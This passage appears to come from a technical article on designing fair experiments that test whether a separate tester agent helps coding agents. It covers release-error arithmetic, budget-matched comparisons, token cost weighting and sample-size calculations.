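A tester can be worth using even if the agents solve no more tasks with it. If its tests fail on an incorrect program that the implementer cannot repair, the number of solved tasks stays the same, but the team knows not to release the program. A team therefore needs separate measurements of how well the tester helps solve tasks and how well it supports release decisions.

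Suppose again that 20% of an implementer's programs are wrong. Assume that its own tests catch 40% of the wrong programs and reject 2% of the correct ones, while a separate tester's tests catch 70% and reject 10%. For every 1,000 programs, with no repairs, the results are:

| | Implementer's tests | Separate tester's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs released | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct programs held back | 16 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
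| Share of released programs that are wrong | 120/904 = 13.3% | 60/780 = 7.7% |

With p as the share of programs that are wrong, d as the fault detection rate and f as the share of correct programs that fail,

P(wrong code | pass) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The separate tester prevents 60 faulty releases, but people have to investigate 220 failures instead of 96. If each investigation costs $50 and the tester costs $2 per program, the extra cost is 124 × $50 + 1,000 × $2 = $8,200. The tester therefore saves money if a faulty release costs more than about $137. A faulty release of a payment service almost certainly costs more than that, but one of a prototype may not.

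This argument justifies better tests, whoever writes them. To justify a separate tester, the team also has to show that the implementer would not produce equally good evidence with the same extra tokens. Sion and April's same-model tester caught more seeded faults than the implementer's own tests, but they did not compare it with an implementer given the tester's extra tokens. Their result is good evidence for adding the extra testing, but weaker evidence that a separate agent needs to do it.

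### Setting up a fair comparison

A team can compare five arrangements on the same tasks:

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| One agent | Writes the code and tests in one context and stops when it considers the task finished |
| One agent, larger budget | Does the same, then makes more attempts until it has spent as much as the two-context arrangement |
| Two contexts | The implementer and tester run on one model, and the tester cannot see the implementer's work |
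| Two contexts, shared notes | The same, except that the tester also reads the implementer's plan and notes |
| Two models | The same as two contexts, except that the tester runs on a different model |

Every arrangement should have the same specification, tools and testing instructions. The one-agent arrangement should also be a fair baseline. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shows a good way to check this. Before testing its changes, it ran its unchanged harness and an established one on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and confirmed that the results agreed.

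#### Matching the budgets

The harness can run the two-context arrangement first, record how many tokens it uses on each task, and give the other arrangements the same limit, except for the single agent with its ordinary budget. Setting the limit task by task is safer than using one average because token use varies so much. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a measurement in which token use differed by a factor of up to 30 between repeated runs of one coding task.

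A plain token count is a poor measure of cost, since input is cheaper than output and repeated input is cheaper still. In Yin and colleagues' study, OpenHands read over three times as many tokens as AgentOrchestra on the software development tasks, but cost $40 instead of $292. *Escher-Loop* (2026), where input cost a quarter as much as output, counts

T = T_out + 0.25 × T_in.

If an output token counts as much as four input tokens, an agent that reads 400,000 tokens and writes 20,000 has the same budget as one that reads 200,000 and writes 70,000. A team should use the weights from its own price list, including any discount for repeated input. With two different models, only the cost in money is comparable, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

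Limits on thinking tokens or time don't equalise computation either. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a chain of agents answered 46.2% of questions correctly and a single agent 33.3% when each system was limited to 100 thinking tokens, but the chain also wrote nearly four times as many visible words. With a limit of 10,000, the single agent led by 54.7% to 51.6%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that teams of agents beat single agents at every deadline, but several agents working at once can use far more tokens in an hour than one.

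Reporting tokens per solved problem also doesn't show whether the separation or the extra computation helped. *ARIADNE* (2026) solved 62 of 150 problems at 49,163 tokens per solved problem, while a rival framework solved 27 at 44,398. *ARIADNE* therefore used about 2.5 times as many tokens in total, and nobody knows how many problems the rival would have solved with that many.

#### Spending the extra budget well

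The single agent should use its larger budget for new attempts in fresh contexts. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), once an agent has condensed its conversation a few times, it improves no faster than it would by making independent attempts. Forcing one long session to continue would make the single agent look worse than it is. *BeyondSWE* (2026) likewise found that in long runs, agents often used their tokens on repeated searches and repairs that failed.

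The harness has to choose one of the attempts without looking at the final tests. It can submit the program that passes the most of the agent's own tests, breaking ties by a rule the team sets beforehand. This choice will sometimes be wrong, and the result should include those errors because they are a limitation of working alone.

#### Judging the programs

People should write or check the final test suite against the specification before the experiment starts, and no agent should see it or any result from it. For each run, the harness should record:

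- the input, repeated input and output tokens, and their cost
- how often the agents ran tests and received the results
- whether the first and last programs pass the human-checked suite
- whether the agents' tests fail on a wrong first program because of a real fault
- whether they raise a false alarm on a correct one

To measure how well the tests show whether a program is ready for release, the team needs a second comparison in which every arrangement tests the same finished programs. Otherwise, an arrangement that produces fewer wrong programs also has fewer faults to find. In this comparison, the implementer with the larger budget should use the extra computation to write more tests in its original context, so that the results show what a separate test writer adds beyond extra computation.

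### How many tasks the comparison needs

Two arrangements that attempt the same task give a paired result, and only the tasks on which they disagree show which is better. Let D be the share of tasks on which exactly one arrangement succeeds, and Δ the difference between their success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of tasks is approximately

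n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²))² / Δ².

In Chen and colleagues' four comparisons, the two prompts led to different outcomes on 8% to 21% of the bugs, with an average of 15%. With D = 0.15 and a difference of five percentage points,

n = (1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470.

The arrangements would then disagree on about 70 tasks, with the better one winning about 47 of them and the other 23. The number of tasks rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

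| Tasks that disagree | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 160 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 240 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 320 |

Many published comparisons are far smaller. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on tax questions, found that several agents scored 6.5 points higher than one agent with a matched budget, but reported the result as inconclusive because it had only 40 cases.

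Running each task several times reduces random variation but is not a substitute for using more tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same arrangement differed by about 7 points on a typical task, more than the average gain from subagents. If a team runs 160 tasks three times each, it has to group the runs by task in the analysis rather than treat them as 480 separate tasks.

The team should also name its main comparison before it sees any results. If it treats four comparisons as equally important, a simple correction is to test each at the 1.25% level, which raises the number of tasks needed from 470 to about 670.

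Testing five arrangements on 470 tasks takes 2,350 runs. Chen and colleagues paid about $1,600 for 2,000 bug repairs, so many teams could afford an experiment on tasks of that size. In Lyu and colleagues' study, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent cost $5.69 per program on ProgramBench. At that price, 2,350 runs would cost more than $13,000, even if no arrangement cost more than the single agent. A smaller team could drop the shared notes and the second model, and compare only the single agent on the larger budget with the two-context arrangement.

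For release evidence, the number of wrong programs matters more than the number of tasks. If 20% of 470 programs are wrong, the team has 94 to measure fault detection on, and a detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If only 5% are wrong, the team has about 24, and the margin doubles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the extreme case of a sample with two defects, where missing one changes the detection rate by 50 points. The team may therefore need to add programs from past work that are known to be wrong, and estimate the false-alarm rate separately on correct programs.

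### Which results would count against separation

Each pair of arrangements answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question | Result that would count against separation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the larger budget and one agent | Do more attempts help on their own? | The larger budget brings as much improvement as adding a tester |
| Two contexts and one agent with the larger budget | Does separation help at equal cost? | Two contexts solve no more tasks and give no better release evidence |
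| Two contexts with and without shared notes | Does isolating the tester help? | Shared notes make no difference to faults found or false alarms |
| Two models and two contexts on one model | Does a different model help? | None, since both arrangements separate the roles |

Comparing a two-context setup to a single agent on its ordinary budget shows whether the whole change is useful, which may be all a manager wants to know, but it can't show whether the separation or the extra computation was the reason.

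If the second model helps, it may simply be better at the task. The team can check this by running that model alone with the larger budget. If it does as well alone as in the mixed pair, the team should switch models and skip the second agent.

A result that is not statistically significant does not by itself count against separation. Suppose the two arrangements solve the same number of 470 tasks but differ on which ones they solve, with different outcomes on 15% of the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their solve rates is then about ±3.5 percentage points, which would rule out the five-point gain the team was looking for but not a two-point gain. The team should decide beforehand on the smallest gain that would justify the tester's cost, and reject separation as a way to solve more tasks if the whole interval lies below that gain.

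Even then, the separate tester may be worth keeping to check code before release. That reason also fails if, on the same programs and at the same cost, the implementer's own tests catch about as many real faults with no more false alarms. If nearly all the programs were correct, the experiment has not tested this, and the team needs harder tasks before it can decide.
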